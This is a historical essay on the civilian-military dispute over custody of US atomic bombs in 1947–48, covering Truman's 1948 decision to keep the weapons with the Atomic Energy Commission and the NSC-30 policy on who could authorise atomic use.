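The bombs were normally kept in pieces, but there was a serious shortage of people who could assemble them. Scientists had built the wartime bombs in a laboratory, largely by trial and error. They had written no operating manuals, and most of them had then left. In the spring of 1947 the staff at Los Alamos were still writing instructions that technicians and military teams could follow.

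Production was also in trouble. The Army had shut down one of the three plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, early in 1946, and the other two were running at reduced power to make them last. Each bomb needed an initiator, a small device that supplied neutrons to start the chain reaction. The polonium in it decayed quickly, so the country needed a working reactor even to maintain the bombs it had. Most of this decline had happened while the Army was in charge. When Groves complained that September about slow work on a process for recovering uranium from reactor waste, Walter Williams, the Commission's director of production and a former Army colonel, replied that the work had drifted under the Army.

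Truman had reserved the use of the bomb to himself in August 1945, but his reaction nearly twenty months later suggests that he had not known how small the stockpile was. He locked the report in his personal safe. On 16 April he approved the year's production plan, and Lilienthal again gave the figures aloud. Truman asked him to write them in and keep the document at the Commission, because it was too sensitive even for the White House files.

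### Who did what at Sandia

In a memorandum of 29 January 1947, backdated to 1 January, the Secretaries of War and the Navy set up the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project under Groves to take over the military work left from the Manhattan Project. It trained officers to assemble bombs at Sandia Base, on the outskirts of Albuquerque, New Mexico. Groves wanted special powers of command, but General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's Chief of Staff, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Chief of Naval Operations, refused him most of them. The charter they approved on 8 July gave him command only over weapons work and technical training at Sandia. But he also had a seat on the Military Liaison Committee, where he could press the Commission to make more bombs.

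It was unclear who was in charge of the weapons at Sandia. Colonel Gilbert Dorland was personally responsible for them and took orders about them from Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager. In the military chain of command, however, Dorland answered to General Robert Montague, who ran the base and reported to Groves. Los Alamos also had its engineering branch, Z Division, at Sandia, where its more than 300 civilian scientists and technicians depended on Montague for housing and workshops.

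That summer General James McCormack, who headed the Commission's Division of Military Application, proposed a short instruction to settle the matter. Carroll Tyler, the Commission's new manager in New Mexico, would take personal responsibility for the stockpile, inspect it regularly and control access to it. Montague would provide the storage buildings and guard them.

The Military Liaison Committee found this too vague. On 13 August its chairman, General Lewis Brereton, asked for a precise division of duties. Groves suggested asking the president to transfer all the weapons to the armed forces, and pointed out that Tyler could not really be responsible for the stockpile unless he commanded the troops who guarded it. McCormack's deputy, Captain James Russell of the Navy, offered to draft a joint order with Groves instead. They agreed on a text the next day, and Tyler and Montague accepted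 it within a week with minor differences. The Commission kept custody but gave up its claim to settle such questions alone.

| Task | Who was responsible in late 1947 |
|---|---|
| Custody, inspection and control of access | The Commission, through Tyler |
| Storage buildings and guards | The armed forces, through Montague |
| Engineering and testing of weapons | Z Division of Los Alamos |
| Assembly in war | Special Weapons Project teams, which Z Division was training |
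| Delivery to the target | Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber force |
| Order to release bombs to the armed forces | The president |

Groves was right about the guards. Tyler could refuse someone access to the bombs, but the soldiers who would have to enforce this answered to Montague and, through him, to Groves. The arrangement could restrain officers who accepted the president's authority but would have done little to stop any who didn't.

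Relations at the base were poor. Groves told his officers there that the Commission's fumbling would soon put weapons work back in military hands, and some civilians thought Montague favoured the military when assigning housing. In November Strauss learned by chance that the Special Weapons Project and the Eighth Air Force were about to hold a training exercise with atomic weapons. By then it was too late for the Commission to send observers. Lilienthal accepted that the failure to tell the Commission was an oversight, but said he expected better.

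### Brereton's request and Bradbury's answer

The joint order did not give the services immediate access to the bombs in a crisis, which was what Brereton most wanted. In September he asked the service secretaries to support a request for custody. John Sullivan, the new Secretary of the Navy, agreed. Eisenhower was more cautious and suggested an agreement that recognized both the Commission's responsibility and the need for an eventual transfer.

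Brereton wrote to the Commission on 12 November, arguing that the armed forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them at any time. Admiral Thorvald Solberg, another member of his committee, raised the matter with the commissioners a week later. Lilienthal understood the argument to be that the services could not rely on a weapon their own people had never handled, stored or maintained. He first responded that custody rested on an executive order, so the president would have to make any change.

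The Commission referred the technical question to Norris Bradbury, a physicist and former naval officer who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos. He advised against the transfer. The bombs in the stockpile, he wrote, were still closer to laboratory devices than to production models. Assembling and testing them depended more on scientists using instruments than on technicians following checklists. A new model, the Mark 4, was supposed to be suitable for production, but nobody could be sure of that before the tests planned for the spring of 1948 at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll.

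Bradbury doubted that the armed forces had people capable of keeping the stockpile ready. He also denied that they needed custody to prepare for war, since crews could train on dummy components. He objected partly because he distrusted the secrecy of the Special Weapons Project and resented its assumption that the Commission existed merely to supply a military operation.

Bradbury's technical case was strong in 1947. Wainstein and colleagues report that even the Military Liaison Committee had to admit, early in 1948, that the services did not yet have the staff or training to take over the weapons. But his argument also showed a weakness in the existing system. Military teams would have to assemble the same temperamental bombs in a war, and officers who could not be trusted to look after them in peacetime might well fail. Brereton could fairly answer that this was a reason to give them more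 practice with real bombs. Bradbury's case would also weaken as the bombs became simpler and the officers better trained.

Wilson's staff took the same view in a study they finished in February 1948. They set out the military's main arguments, including the risk that divided responsibility would cause confusion in an emergency. Largely for Bradbury's reasons, they recommended that the Commission keep the weapons for the time being and reconsider the question early in 1949. The General Advisory Committee supported them unanimously.

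### Emergency transfer and the time it took

As long as the Commission kept the bombs, it needed a fast way to hand them over. According to the Department of Defense, everyone involved recognized this in early 1948, and by the middle of April Wilson could report that the arrangements for an emergency transfer were complete. Roger Kyes, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, described the procedure in 1953 in a letter that Wainstein and colleagues summarize. It had four steps:

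1. The president issued a directive to transfer the weapons.
2. The Commission and the Department of Defense notified their main field offices.
3. Those offices notified the storage sites.
4. At each site, the Commission's custodian handed the weapons over to the service that operated it.

The Commission's field office in New Mexico, the Special Weapons Project and the Air Force's supply command worked out the last step in detail, with a separate plan for each site. The Commission told the White House in 1953 that it tested the procedure regularly and that an order would reach a storage site twelve minutes after the president acted. Kyes found the plan satisfactory but the estimate too optimistic. He wrote that it seemed to assume ideal conditions, when in an emergency officials would have to reach many people in widely scattered places.

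The Air Force's 1948 emergency war plan, HARROW, called for dropping thirty atomic bombs on the Soviet Union within thirty days of the start of a war. Aircraft would carry assembled bombs from the United States to forward bases and attack from there before the bombs lost their readiness. The country's two assembly teams would have had to prepare the bombs. General George Kenney, the head of Strategic Air Command, warned that it could be five days before a single bomber took off with an atomic bomb, and thirty before a full bomber group could attack.

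| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Transfer order reaches a storage site (Commission's estimate, 1953) | 12 minutes |
| One team assembles one bomb | 24 to 36 hours |
| First atomic bomber takes off (Kenney) | Up to 5 days |
| Two teams assemble thirteen bombs, the whole stockpile at the end of 1947 | 7 to 10½ days |
| Two teams assemble thirty bombs | 15 to 22½ days |
| HARROW's deadline for thirty bombs | 30 days |

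For HARROW, each of the two teams would have had to assemble fifteen bombs, which would have taken at least half of the thirty days even if they had worked without a break. The plan also required more than twice as many bombs as the country had at the start of 1948.

The Commission's twelve minutes were less than one per cent of the shortest time for assembling one bomb, and one six-hundredth of Kenney's five days. If the Pentagon's doubts were justified and the order had taken a hundred times as long, it would have arrived after twenty hours, a serious delay for the first bomb but a small part of the time needed for thirty. In early 1948, then, passing the order through a civilian agency would probably have added minutes, or at worst some hours, to preparations that took days or weeks.

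The comparison is rough, partly because the figures come from different years. By 1953 the Commission held more than a thousand weapons, and its estimate may not show how fast an order would have travelled in 1948. The twelve minutes also cover only the time between the president's action and the order's arrival. They exclude any time he spent deciding and the time needed to check a bomb, hand it over and move it.

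Moving the weapons could have taken much longer than sending the order. Crews had to take each bomb out of storage, get it to an assembly team, load it onto an aircraft and fly it to a forward base. They would have had to do most of this whoever held the bombs. But the services wanted custody partly so that they could store weapons within quick reach, and civilian custody added delay for any bomb they would have kept nearer to its aircraft. Kenney's five days may include some of that delay, but Wainstein and colleagues do not break the figure down.

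Civilian custody may also have slowed training. Officers who looked after real bombs every day might have learned to assemble them sooner, and Wainstein and colleagues list tight civilian control as one reason so few officers understood atomic weapons. They also blame the secrecy of the Manhattan Engineer District, which the Army had run. Kenney wanted the Air Force to control the stockpile, but he also asked for a simpler bomb, a stockpile of 200 and more assembly teams. His pressure led to more training, and by the following year planners expected teams to assemble bombs much faster, although the Commission still had custody of the weapons.

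## The 1948 dispute over military custody

At the end of February 1948, Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia's government. Early in March, General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, cabled from Berlin that the Soviet attitude had changed in a way he could not define, and that war might come suddenly. On 3 March, Lilienthal told the Military Liaison Committee that only the president could decide who should have custody of the bombs. Brereton at once asked Forrestal to take up the matter "without delay".

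The military side soon had new leaders. Groves had just retired, and Nichols succeeded him as head of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project. Donald Carpenter, a vice-president of the Remington Arms Company, agreed to replace Brereton for six months as the Military Liaison Committee's first civilian chairman. On 11 March Truman called in Lilienthal, Royall and Nichols and told them he would not tolerate a repeat of the previous year's squabbling. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Lilienthal thought the president had stressed civilian control, while Nichols thought he had stressed close cooperation, which to Nichols meant giving the bombs to the armed forces.

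Later that month the three service secretaries asked Forrestal to put the question to Truman, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported them a week later. In a letter quoted by Wellerstein, the Joint Chiefs wrote that "neither prompt nor effective employment" of the bombs was certain unless the military had custody and could prepare them for use. Forrestal had a letter to Truman drafted, but before signing it he consulted General Carl Spaatz, the Air Force Chief of Staff. Spaatz strongly favoured military custody but admitted that he did not know enough to be fully confident the services could take over immediately. *The Formative Years*, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's official history of the period, records that on 30 March Forrestal put the matter aside until Carpenter had studied it.

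Wellerstein reports that about a week after the Joint Chiefs' letter, Truman told the commissioners that the military perhaps had a point, though he did not want to settle the question then. He added, of atomic weapons, "I certainly don't want to have to use them again, ever."

### What the military meant by custody

On 24 May Carpenter flew to Albuquerque with his committee and all the commissioners except Lilienthal. They spent two days at Sandia watching military teams assemble bombs and learning how technicians inspected and tested components. Then they went up to Los Alamos to hear Bradbury.

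Bradbury based a new argument on the Commission's recent tests of three new designs at Eniwetok. The first had exploded with the force of 37,000 tons of TNT, nearly twice that of the Nagasaki bomb. The tests had made almost every component in the stockpile obsolete. In many cases the laboratory could not just send out a new part, so the whole weapon would have to come back to Sandia for modification. Any transfer to the armed forces would therefore be temporary. Routine inspection also showed designers what to improve, and Bradbury doubted that even the best military technicians could do that part of the work. He thought readiness in a crisis depended on procedures worked out in advance, not on whether the custodians were soldiers or civilians.

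Nichols replied at Sandia the next day, citing what he called two basic military principles. The first was that a single military command had to control every weapon in a battle plan during an emergency. The second was that a weapon became reliable only when the men who would use it had taken it apart, repaired it and reassembled it themselves. He pointed out that the armed forces had planned, built and guarded the new storage sites, which were far from Los Alamos. Montague added that his teams were already doing all the essential work of custody.

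During these meetings the Military Liaison Committee told the Commission what it meant by the word. The Department of Defense lists six responsibilities:

1. accounting for weapons and their components, both nuclear and nonnuclear;
2. protecting them in storage;
3. inspecting them;
4. repairing components when necessary, within the custodian's abilities;
5. making weapons available for training combat personnel, through inspections, drills and manoeuvres;
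6. making weapons available to scientists who were studying how to improve them.

None of these duties involved a decision to attack. The sixth was meant to satisfy Bradbury, since the laboratory would still have access to the bombs. Soldiers at the storage sites were already performing the second. A transfer would have changed who could decide to take a bomb out of storage, but if Montague was right, the soldiers were already doing most of the other duties too, and the daily work would have changed very little.

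### Carpenter's compromise and Lilienthal's refusal

Carpenter left New Mexico believing he had the basis for an agreement. On 2 June he told Nichols to draft recommendations that would let the military withdraw bombs for training or possible use in a national emergency. Years later, in an account quoted by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, he described the safeguard he had in mind. The Secretary of Defense could order a withdrawal, but his order would have to pass down two separate chains of command, so that no officer below him could release a bomb on his own.

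This was a better protection against a disobedient officer than the Commission had at Sandia, where the guards answered only to their military superiors. It also fitted badly with Nichols's argument, in the memorandum he drafted for Carpenter, that authority should run "straight and clean" from the commander-in-chief to the fighting units, and that things went wrong when one function had "two masters". But for Truman the important feature of Carpenter's plan was that it would have let the Secretary of Defense order a bomb out of storage. Under the Atomic Energy Act, only the president could order the Commission to hand one over.

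Carpenter wanted the Commission and the military to make a joint recommendation to Truman. He sent the commissioners draft minutes of the Sandia meetings that would have let them agree to one, and they saw this as an attempt to force them to agree. The Commission's scientific advisers were less opposed to a transfer than Lilienthal was. When the General Advisory Committee met on 4 June, most members seemed to think that the armed forces could learn to inspect and test the bombs in time, although Nichols had underestimated the difficulties. They suggested transferring part of the stockpile. Hewlett and Duncan call this a practical idea that neither side was likely to accept, because both were arguing about principles.

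By the middle of June, Pentagon leaders had lost patience. On 17 June Forrestal's War Council, which brought together the service secretaries and chiefs, agreed that the Commission was "engaging in dilatory tactics". The next day the commissioners met Carpenter's committee to discuss Nichols's memorandum. Lilienthal said that after long study the commissioners had decided the transfer "required a higher cost than its advantages justified". He said the issue went beyond technical problems to basic policy, which only the president could decide. Carpenter tried for almost two hours to find a way around this position but failed.

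Strauss, who still hoped for a compromise, urged Forrestal to talk to the Commission before going to Truman. Forrestal and Lilienthal had lunch at the Pentagon on 23 June, the day before the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin and shortly before Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe. Forrestal's press office had a statement ready announcing the transfer. The two men did not reach an agreement, though Lilienthal conceded that the Commission could not keep custody of any bombs sent to bases in England.

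A meeting with all the commissioners on 30 June went no better. Vannevar Bush argued that if technical difficulties stood in the way, the two sides should identify them and train people to overcome them. Royall wanted a policy on whether the country would use the bomb, a question the National Security Council took up that September in its paper NSC-30. Lilienthal suspected that the military was using the narrow question of custody to get an answer to this much larger one. Forrestal and Lilienthal agreed to send the president separate statements.

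Lilienthal already had reason to expect to win. On 30 June Clark Clifford, Truman's legal and political adviser, raised the matter with the president, who replied that "as long as I am in the White House" he would oppose taking the weapons from their present custodians, according to Wainstein and colleagues. The military would get them only on his specific order, when they were needed.

Truman told Forrestal something similar on 15 July, when Forrestal asked him for a hearing. Truman said he intended to keep the decision to use the bomb in his own hands and did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" to choose the moment. Forrestal answered that the military did not intend to limit the president's freedom of action, but he questioned whether it was wise to rely on one agency to maintain a weapon that another would have to use. Truman agreed to hear both sides on 21 July.

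### Fifteen minutes at the White House

Both men wrote accounts of the meeting within a day. Lilienthal began dictating his account as soon as he returned to his office and finished it at home the next morning. The National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President July 21, 1948* (1948) reproduces it. Forrestal's much shorter diary entry is in the National Security Archive's *21 July 1948 Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948).

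The meeting began at four o'clock and lasted 15 minutes. Lilienthal thought Truman looked "worn and grim". Forrestal had wanted Lilienthal to come alone, but Lilienthal had insisted on bringing the other four commissioners. He sat directly in front of the president and declined to speak first, since it was the military that wanted a change.

Forrestal let Carpenter speak first. Carpenter, who was attending his first meeting with a president, nervously read Forrestal's long memorandum aloud. When he proposed to continue with the supporting papers, Truman stopped him with "I can read".

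Lilienthal learned from this and did not read his own letter aloud. He told Truman that it covered the technical points, but that the real issue was broad policy, which the president had thought about more than any other living man. Instructing him, Lilienthal said, would be like teaching grandmother how to spin. Truman chuckled. Lilienthal also read out the passage of the Act that let the president transfer weapons, and said the Commission could hand them over effectively whenever he decided an emergency required it.

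Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, tried to answer by comparing the bomb to goods that a manufacturer improves after salesmen hear customers' complaints. He then mentioned a scientist at Los Alamos who thought that the law did not allow the military to have the bomb, and probably thought that the country should not use it anyway. In Lilienthal's account, which Wellerstein quotes, Truman said that he didn't think the country should use it either, unless "we absolutely have to". He told them, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." He said it was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people".

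Forrestal interrupted to appeal to Truman, a former artillery officer, as "an old weaponeer" who knew how important it was to get used to a new weapon. Royall then complained that 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy was going into weapons, and said this made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Truman said he would decide later, and that this was no time "to be juggling an atom bomb around". On the way out, Forrestal patted Lilienthal's arm and told him the amenities had been observed.

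Forrestal's entry leaves out these vivid details. He condensed his own side's case to two main reasons, that the user of the bomb should have custody of it and that authority should be concentrated. He summarized Lilienthal's case fairly, including the claim that the bomb was no ordinary weapon and had wide diplomatic implications. He recorded Truman as saying that the responsibility for using the bomb was the president's, that he proposed to keep that responsibility, and that he would reserve his decision on custody.

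Forrestal's and Lilienthal's accounts agree on the main arguments and the result, but Forrestal does not mention Symington's salesmen, Royall's complaint or Truman's words about women and children. He may have left them out because they embarrassed his side, or because he was writing a summary. Truman's most quoted statement on the nature of the bomb therefore depends on Lilienthal's account. Lilienthal wrote it down promptly, but he was delighted to hear it, which may have affected how he recorded it.

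### The four arguments for military custody

Forrestal made a better case in his memorandum than his colleagues did in person. He began by pointing out that responsibility was divided, since the Commission held the bombs but the armed forces had to do the final assembly and deliver them. He wrote that in a surprise attack this would create an "unreasonable risk of mistake, confusion and failure to act" quickly enough.

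Lilienthal had told him in June that a message from the president could reach Sandia within thirty minutes, a short delay compared with the day or more needed to assemble a bomb. An atomic surprise attack also seemed some years off. In January a presidential commission on air policy, chaired by Thomas Finletter, had advised the country to be ready for one by January 1953. Confusion was a more serious risk than delay. At the lunch on 23 June, Royall, the Secretary of the Army, had seemed unaware of the emergency procedures. This supported Forrestal's fears, but explaining and rehearsing the procedures could fix the problem.

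His second argument was that crews who might have to use the bomb should know its defects, be able to alter it in an emergency and have confidence in it, which required constant inspection and handling. This was a good reason to give the military more access to the bombs, but a weaker one for giving it custody. Admiral William Parsons, who had worked on the wartime bomb, had said in February that people should stop believing only an Einstein could assemble or test one. But he proposed that soldiers and civilians inspect the bombs together, which did not require a transfer. Crews could already practise on bombs without the fissile core, since according to Lilienthal's notes someone on the military side complained of getting them "without the hot stuff". Forrestal himself said that the services needed another four months before they could take over.

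The third argument, dispersal, was the strongest. If the armed forces held the bombs, they could store them near the aircraft that would carry them. That summer the bombers were in Europe and the bombs were in the United States, and Lilienthal had admitted that the Commission could not look after weapons in England. In September military leaders told Truman that storage facilities in Britain would save ten days in an emergency, far more than speeding up an order to Sandia could. The Commission had no good technical answer, but the Act already allowed the president to send particular bombs to particular bases, so he could gain the ten days without transferring the whole stockpile to the military. Moving bombs abroad during the blockade would also have been a serious diplomatic step, which gave him a reason to decide each case himself.

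Finally, Forrestal argued that military custody would help research, because users would discover faults and suggest improvements. The Commission clearly had the better case on this point, since the military could report faults without having custody of the weapons. Los Alamos was also about to replace most of the components in the stockpile, and a transfer would have put another agency between the designers and the bombs they had to modify.

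The technical arguments supported joint inspection, more training and perhaps the transfer of a few bombs, much as the General Advisory Committee had suggested. They did not justify transferring all the bombs in July 1948 or having the Commission keep them permanently.

The Commission therefore relied in the end on the argument for civilian control, but that term was imprecise, because Forrestal, Royall and Symington were civilians too. Its stronger argument was that custody gave the president practical control over the weapons. As President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* points out, the armed forces could not use weapons they did not possess. Forrestal's assurance that nobody wanted to limit Truman's freedom was probably sincere, but it could not bind a later commander under pressure.

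### Truman's decision

On 22 July James Webb, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, gave Truman a memorandum the president had requested. Webb advised leaving the bombs with the Commission "at least for the present". The next day Truman told Forrestal at a cabinet meeting that he had decided against the transfer.

Truman announced the decision on 24 July in a statement accompanying the Commission's semi-annual report to Congress. He called custody of atomic weapons, along with research and development, one of "the proper functions of the civil authorities". He said the Eniwetok tests vindicated the public's faith in civilian control, and he praised the Commission and the military for working together. He also mentioned his own grave responsibility for any use of the bomb in a national emergency.

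Forrestal had not received an advance copy, and he was annoyed that Truman had overruled him in public. Carpenter recalled that Forrestal talked for a while of resigning. Truman's formal letter reached him only on 6 August. In it the president gave four reasons for his decision: public policy, the close relation between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the general world situation.

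Carpenter persuaded Forrestal to concentrate on getting the bombs quickly in an emergency. On 28 July Forrestal ordered a review of the transfer plans, and the service chiefs told the Special Weapons Project to train enough people to take full custody if a president ever allowed it. In December the Commission and the Special Weapons Project held an exercise called Operation Unlimited. Their Washington headquarters sent out code words at the same moment, and staff at Sandia handed over dummy weapons. The exercise went well, and its directors recommended repeating it every six months. Carpenter later said that the dispute had drawn so much attention to the Commission's shortcomings that it led to a "vastly improved procedure".

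### Why Truman refused

Truman's letter is the most formal statement of his reasons, but he had probably made up his mind weeks before he wrote it. Three of its four grounds resemble points in Webb's memorandum, which cited public policy, the Commission's good record and the delicate international situation. The fourth, the link between custody and research, was the Commission's argument. Truman may well have found these reasons convincing, but he could also have used them because they were convenient.

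Webb also pointed out that the Navy and the Air Force were fighting over which of them would carry out an atomic attack, and that Forrestal had not settled the dispute. He had been blunter in private. He told Lilienthal about a White House meeting on 25 May at which Truman had given each of the Joint Chiefs written instructions that included a reprimand, apparently because Forrestal could not make them obey. Webb thought it "a terrible prospect" to hand atomic bombs to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services". Truman's letter to Forrestal does not include this argument among its grounds, and he had good reason to leave it out. Webb's memorandum put the argument to Truman in writing the day before he announced his decision to Forrestal, but it does not show how much weight Truman gave it.

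Wellerstein puts more weight on Truman's horror of the bomb. The best evidence is a conversation in mid-May, when the commissioners told Truman about the Eniwetok tests. Truman said he had given the order for Hiroshima and Nagasaki and did not want to do it again, "ever". When Lilienthal told him the Commission did not want to use the bombs either, Truman replied, "That's why I believe in a civilian Commission." He was directly linking his dislike of the weapon to who should keep it. This supports Wellerstein's larger thesis that the shock of August 1945 continued to shape Truman's policy.

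Although the bomb horrified Truman and he did not want to use it, he wanted more powerful ones and saw their value as a threat. In the same conversation he said that until peace was certain there was "nothing else to do" but continue with the weapons, and that if Stalin could see one of the new bombs, there would be no question of another war. Horror alone does not explain why he refused to transfer custody, since he could have given the armed forces the bombs and still forbidden their use without his order. He must also have doubted that forbidding it would be enough, and his remark about the lieutenant-colonel suggests that he did.

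Much of this evidence comes from Lilienthal, as the table shows.

| Date | What Truman said or wrote | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 1948 | He believed in a civilian Commission because it did not want to use the bomb | Lilienthal |
| 30 June 1948 | He would oppose a transfer as long as he was in the White House | Lilienthal, from Clifford |
| 15 July 1948 | No "dashing lieutenant-colonel" would decide when to drop a bomb | Forrestal |
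| 21 July 1948 | The bomb "isn't a military weapon" | Lilienthal |
| 21 July 1948 | The responsibility for use was his, and he would keep it | Forrestal |
| 23 July 1948 | Political considerations ruled out a transfer for now | Forrestal |
| 6 August 1948 | Four grounds, beginning with public policy | Truman's own letter |

Wellerstein (2012) writes in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* that Lilienthal thought the military was much too eager to use atomic weapons. Lilienthal also believed that a new agency's first years determined its later powers, so he was defending the Commission's position as well as a principle. With so much at stake, he had reason to remember Truman as an ally and his own opponents as fools. Lilienthal is also the source for Webb's private remarks about the services.

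His account may still be accurate. Henry Wallace, who had no part in the custody dispute, recorded very similar feelings in August 1945, when Truman spoke to him of "all those kids". Forrestal's diary is especially valuable because Forrestal wanted the opposite result, yet he twice recorded that Truman meant to keep the decision to use the bomb for himself. The desire for personal control is therefore Truman's best-documented motive. His horror of the weapon and his distrust of the services are both plausible reasons for it.

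Forrestal's diary also contains the main evidence that Truman had an electoral motive. According to Wainstein and colleagues, Forrestal recorded that on 23 July Truman attributed his decision to political considerations about the coming election and said he could look at the question again afterwards. Truman was running for a full term that November. A transfer would have reversed a popular principle that Congress had written into law only two years earlier, and Webb's memorandum had mentioned public opinion. Truman also announced his refusal publicly without warning Forrestal, which seems consistent with an electoral motive.

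Forrestal may have preferred to think he had lost because of the election rather than on the merits, and Truman may have been softening bad news. The election explanation can be tested because Truman won and could have changed his mind afterward if the election had been his main reason.

Forrestal raised custody again on 16 September 1948, and Truman put him off. In March 1949 Nichols tried to win the support of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and Forrestal left office at the end of that month. On 5 April Truman received a letter from Senator Millard Tydings recommending that the military take custody of the bombs and control of their production. Truman told the General Advisory Committee about the letter the next day. Oppenheimer told Lilienthal that the president said at the meeting that he had already decided both questions, and that they would stay decided for as long as he had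 anything to do with it.

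## Who could order atomic use, 1948 to 1952

In the spring of 1948, while Forrestal was fighting for custody of the bombs, Secretary of the Army Kenneth Royall asked who had the power to order their use. In a memorandum on atomic warfare sent to the National Security Council on 19 May, he wrote that the Army was basing its war plans on the bomb, but that he doubted its use was firm government policy and understood that some people questioned it on moral grounds. He wanted a high-level decision on whether the United States would use atomic weapons in a war, in what circumstances, and against what kinds of targets.

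He also wanted to know who would give the order. He wrote that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might use the bomb "on their own initiative", or the government might reserve the decision for the president or another official. He asked for a clear answer so that the country could respond to a sudden attack without delay.

In July 1948 Truman told Forrestal that the decision to use atomic weapons was his. He had no doubt about this, but nobody had written it down as policy. Marshall's note of August 1945 had required the president's express authority to release a bomb "over Japan", and the war with Japan was over. Early in 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who was planning a strategic striking force, wrote that someone at a very high level, "probably" the president, would choose the times and targets of atomic attacks. The website President and the Bomb quotes this as evidence that officers expected orders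 from above but had no formal rule about who would give them.

The State Department noted that it had never officially received Royall's question. Edmund Gullion, a department official, found it hard to see who could hold the authority except the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs. *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*, from The President and the Bomb, takes his answer as a sign that it was not at all obvious that the president alone would decide. Gullion also wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to join the discussion, because it knew the stockpile and had no seat on the Council.

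### NSC-30, paragraph by paragraph

The National Security Council's staff drafted a reply over the summer, working from an Air Force paper with help from the State Department, the three services and the Central Intelligence Agency. On 10 September, with Berlin under blockade, they circulated the fourteen-paragraph *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, known as NSC-30.

Royall had asked what the policy on atomic weapons was. NSC 30 instead considered whether it was wise to set one yet, and concluded that it was not. It argued that nobody could foresee the circumstances of a future war, so a rule made in advance, whether for or against using the bomb, would be "a prescription preceding diagnosis". It also argued that if governments could not prevent war, it was futile to hope they could keep particular weapons out of one. NSC 30 acknowledged that a firm decision would help military planners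 a little, but held that they could manage without one because they would plan to use every weapon the country had.

In paragraphs 5 to 7, NSC 30 warned that deliberating over the bomb's use, even if the decision favoured it, might put a moral question before the American people before they understood what it meant for their security. If the public was going to decide, the paper argued, it should do so in a real emergency. Official discussion would also reach the Soviet government, and the slightest hint that Washington might hold back could provoke the aggression it wanted to prevent. Western Europeans depended on the bomb for what security they had. A public debate about its morality would please the Soviet bloc and "the world's radical fringe" but frighten America's friends.

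Paragraphs 8 to 10 dealt with international control. Talks at the United Nations had failed, and the drafters blamed the Soviet Union, Poland and Ukraine. Until an enforceable system existed, they opposed any commitment that would deny the United States the use of the bomb in a war. In paragraph 11 they left the choice of targets mainly to the military. However, they also wanted to combine political and military responsibility so that the conduct of a war would serve the country's lasting aims, but did not explain how to do this.

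The last three paragraphs were the conclusions:

- Paragraph 12: the military establishment must be ready to use all appropriate means promptly, including atomic weapons, and must plan accordingly.
- Paragraph 13: the chief executive would decide on the use of atomic weapons in war "when he considers such decision to be required".
- Paragraph 14: nobody should seek a decision now on whether to use the bomb, or on when and in what circumstances.

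The argument about Soviet reactions was a good reason not to renounce the bomb publicly. It was a weaker reason to keep a small group from working out in secret when an attack would make sense and which targets to avoid. The drafters also did not discuss Congress or the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, and they considered how to reassure allies without asking whether any ally's consent should be required.

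*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes William Perry and Tom Collina giving the usual explanation for presidential control, that it had nothing to do with speed and "everything to do with never using [atomic weapons] again". This matches what Truman said in private but not the documents that turned his practice into policy. Royall wanted to avoid delay, and the drafters of NSC-30 wanted to keep the country free to use the bomb. Knight-Boyle dates the first change in the reasons for sole authority to the Korean War, but in 1948 people who wanted to prevent an atomic attack and people who wanted to be ready for one could both support paragraph 13.

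### What the Council approved

Accounts differ on how much of NSC-30 became policy. The most detailed is *United States Policies Governing the Use of Certain New Weapons*, a Defense Department paper from about early 1949. According to this paper, the Council adopted the first two conclusions on 16 September and rejected the third because it would "improperly absolve" the Council of its responsibility for planning atomic use. State Department records also show that the Council approved only paragraphs 12 and 13. Both were late additions, and George Kennan, who ran the State Department's planning staff, wrote that they were the main difference between the final text and the draft his superiors had approved in July.

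The National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952), written four years later, gives a slightly different account of the outcome. It quotes paragraphs 12 and 13 as the adopted conclusions, but adds that because of them nobody sought a decision on whether or when to use the bomb. The Council therefore followed paragraph 14 in practice, although it had refused to endorse it.

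According to at least one later chronology, Truman signed NSC-30. Wellerstein (2025) describes his "tacit approval", which is safer because the accounts of the Council's action mention no signature. Whether he signed matters less than it might for another policy, because the Council was confirming a power he already claimed. Its decision bound his subordinates and ruled out the possibility, raised by Royall, that the Joint Chiefs might act alone.

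Truman had meanwhile given the military an informal answer to Royall's other question. At a White House briefing on 13 September, he told Forrestal, Royall and two of the service chiefs that he prayed he would never have to make such a decision, but that no one should doubt he would make it if necessary. Wellerstein reports that James Webb visited Lilienthal later that day. Webb told him that Truman was "blue now, mighty blue", and that Forrestal was pushing the president hard, without much success, to decide that the bombs would be used.

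### Planning for a decision nobody had made

State Department officials had a few days, and in one case a few hours, to comment on NSC-30. John Hickerson, who ran European affairs, agreed that the government should not decide yet, but he worried about how it would eventually decide. He understood the Air Force to believe that any atomic attacks would almost have to come at the start of a war, because later the Soviet Union would have better fighter and radar defences and might have captured some of the best American air bases. A president might therefore have to decide on "a very few hours' notice without full consideration of all the factors involved". Hickerson wanted a small, secret group to work out the arguments on both sides beforehand.

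In *NSC Paper no. 30 on U.S. Policy on Atomic Warfare*, Butterworth, the director of Far Eastern affairs, pointed out that the military would have to plan on using the bomb. If a major war came, the military would have little alternative but to recommend the plan it had, and the president would have no alternative but to accept. "Thus, in effect, the paper actually decides the issue," he wrote. He assumed that someone would use atomic weapons in such a war and thought the useful questions were when and how. Bombing great cities, for example, might rally the enemy's population and lengthen the war.

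Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, also expected pressure from voters. He wrote that Americans would refuse to accept casualties that a shorter war might have prevented, and that this might force even an unwilling president to use the bomb.

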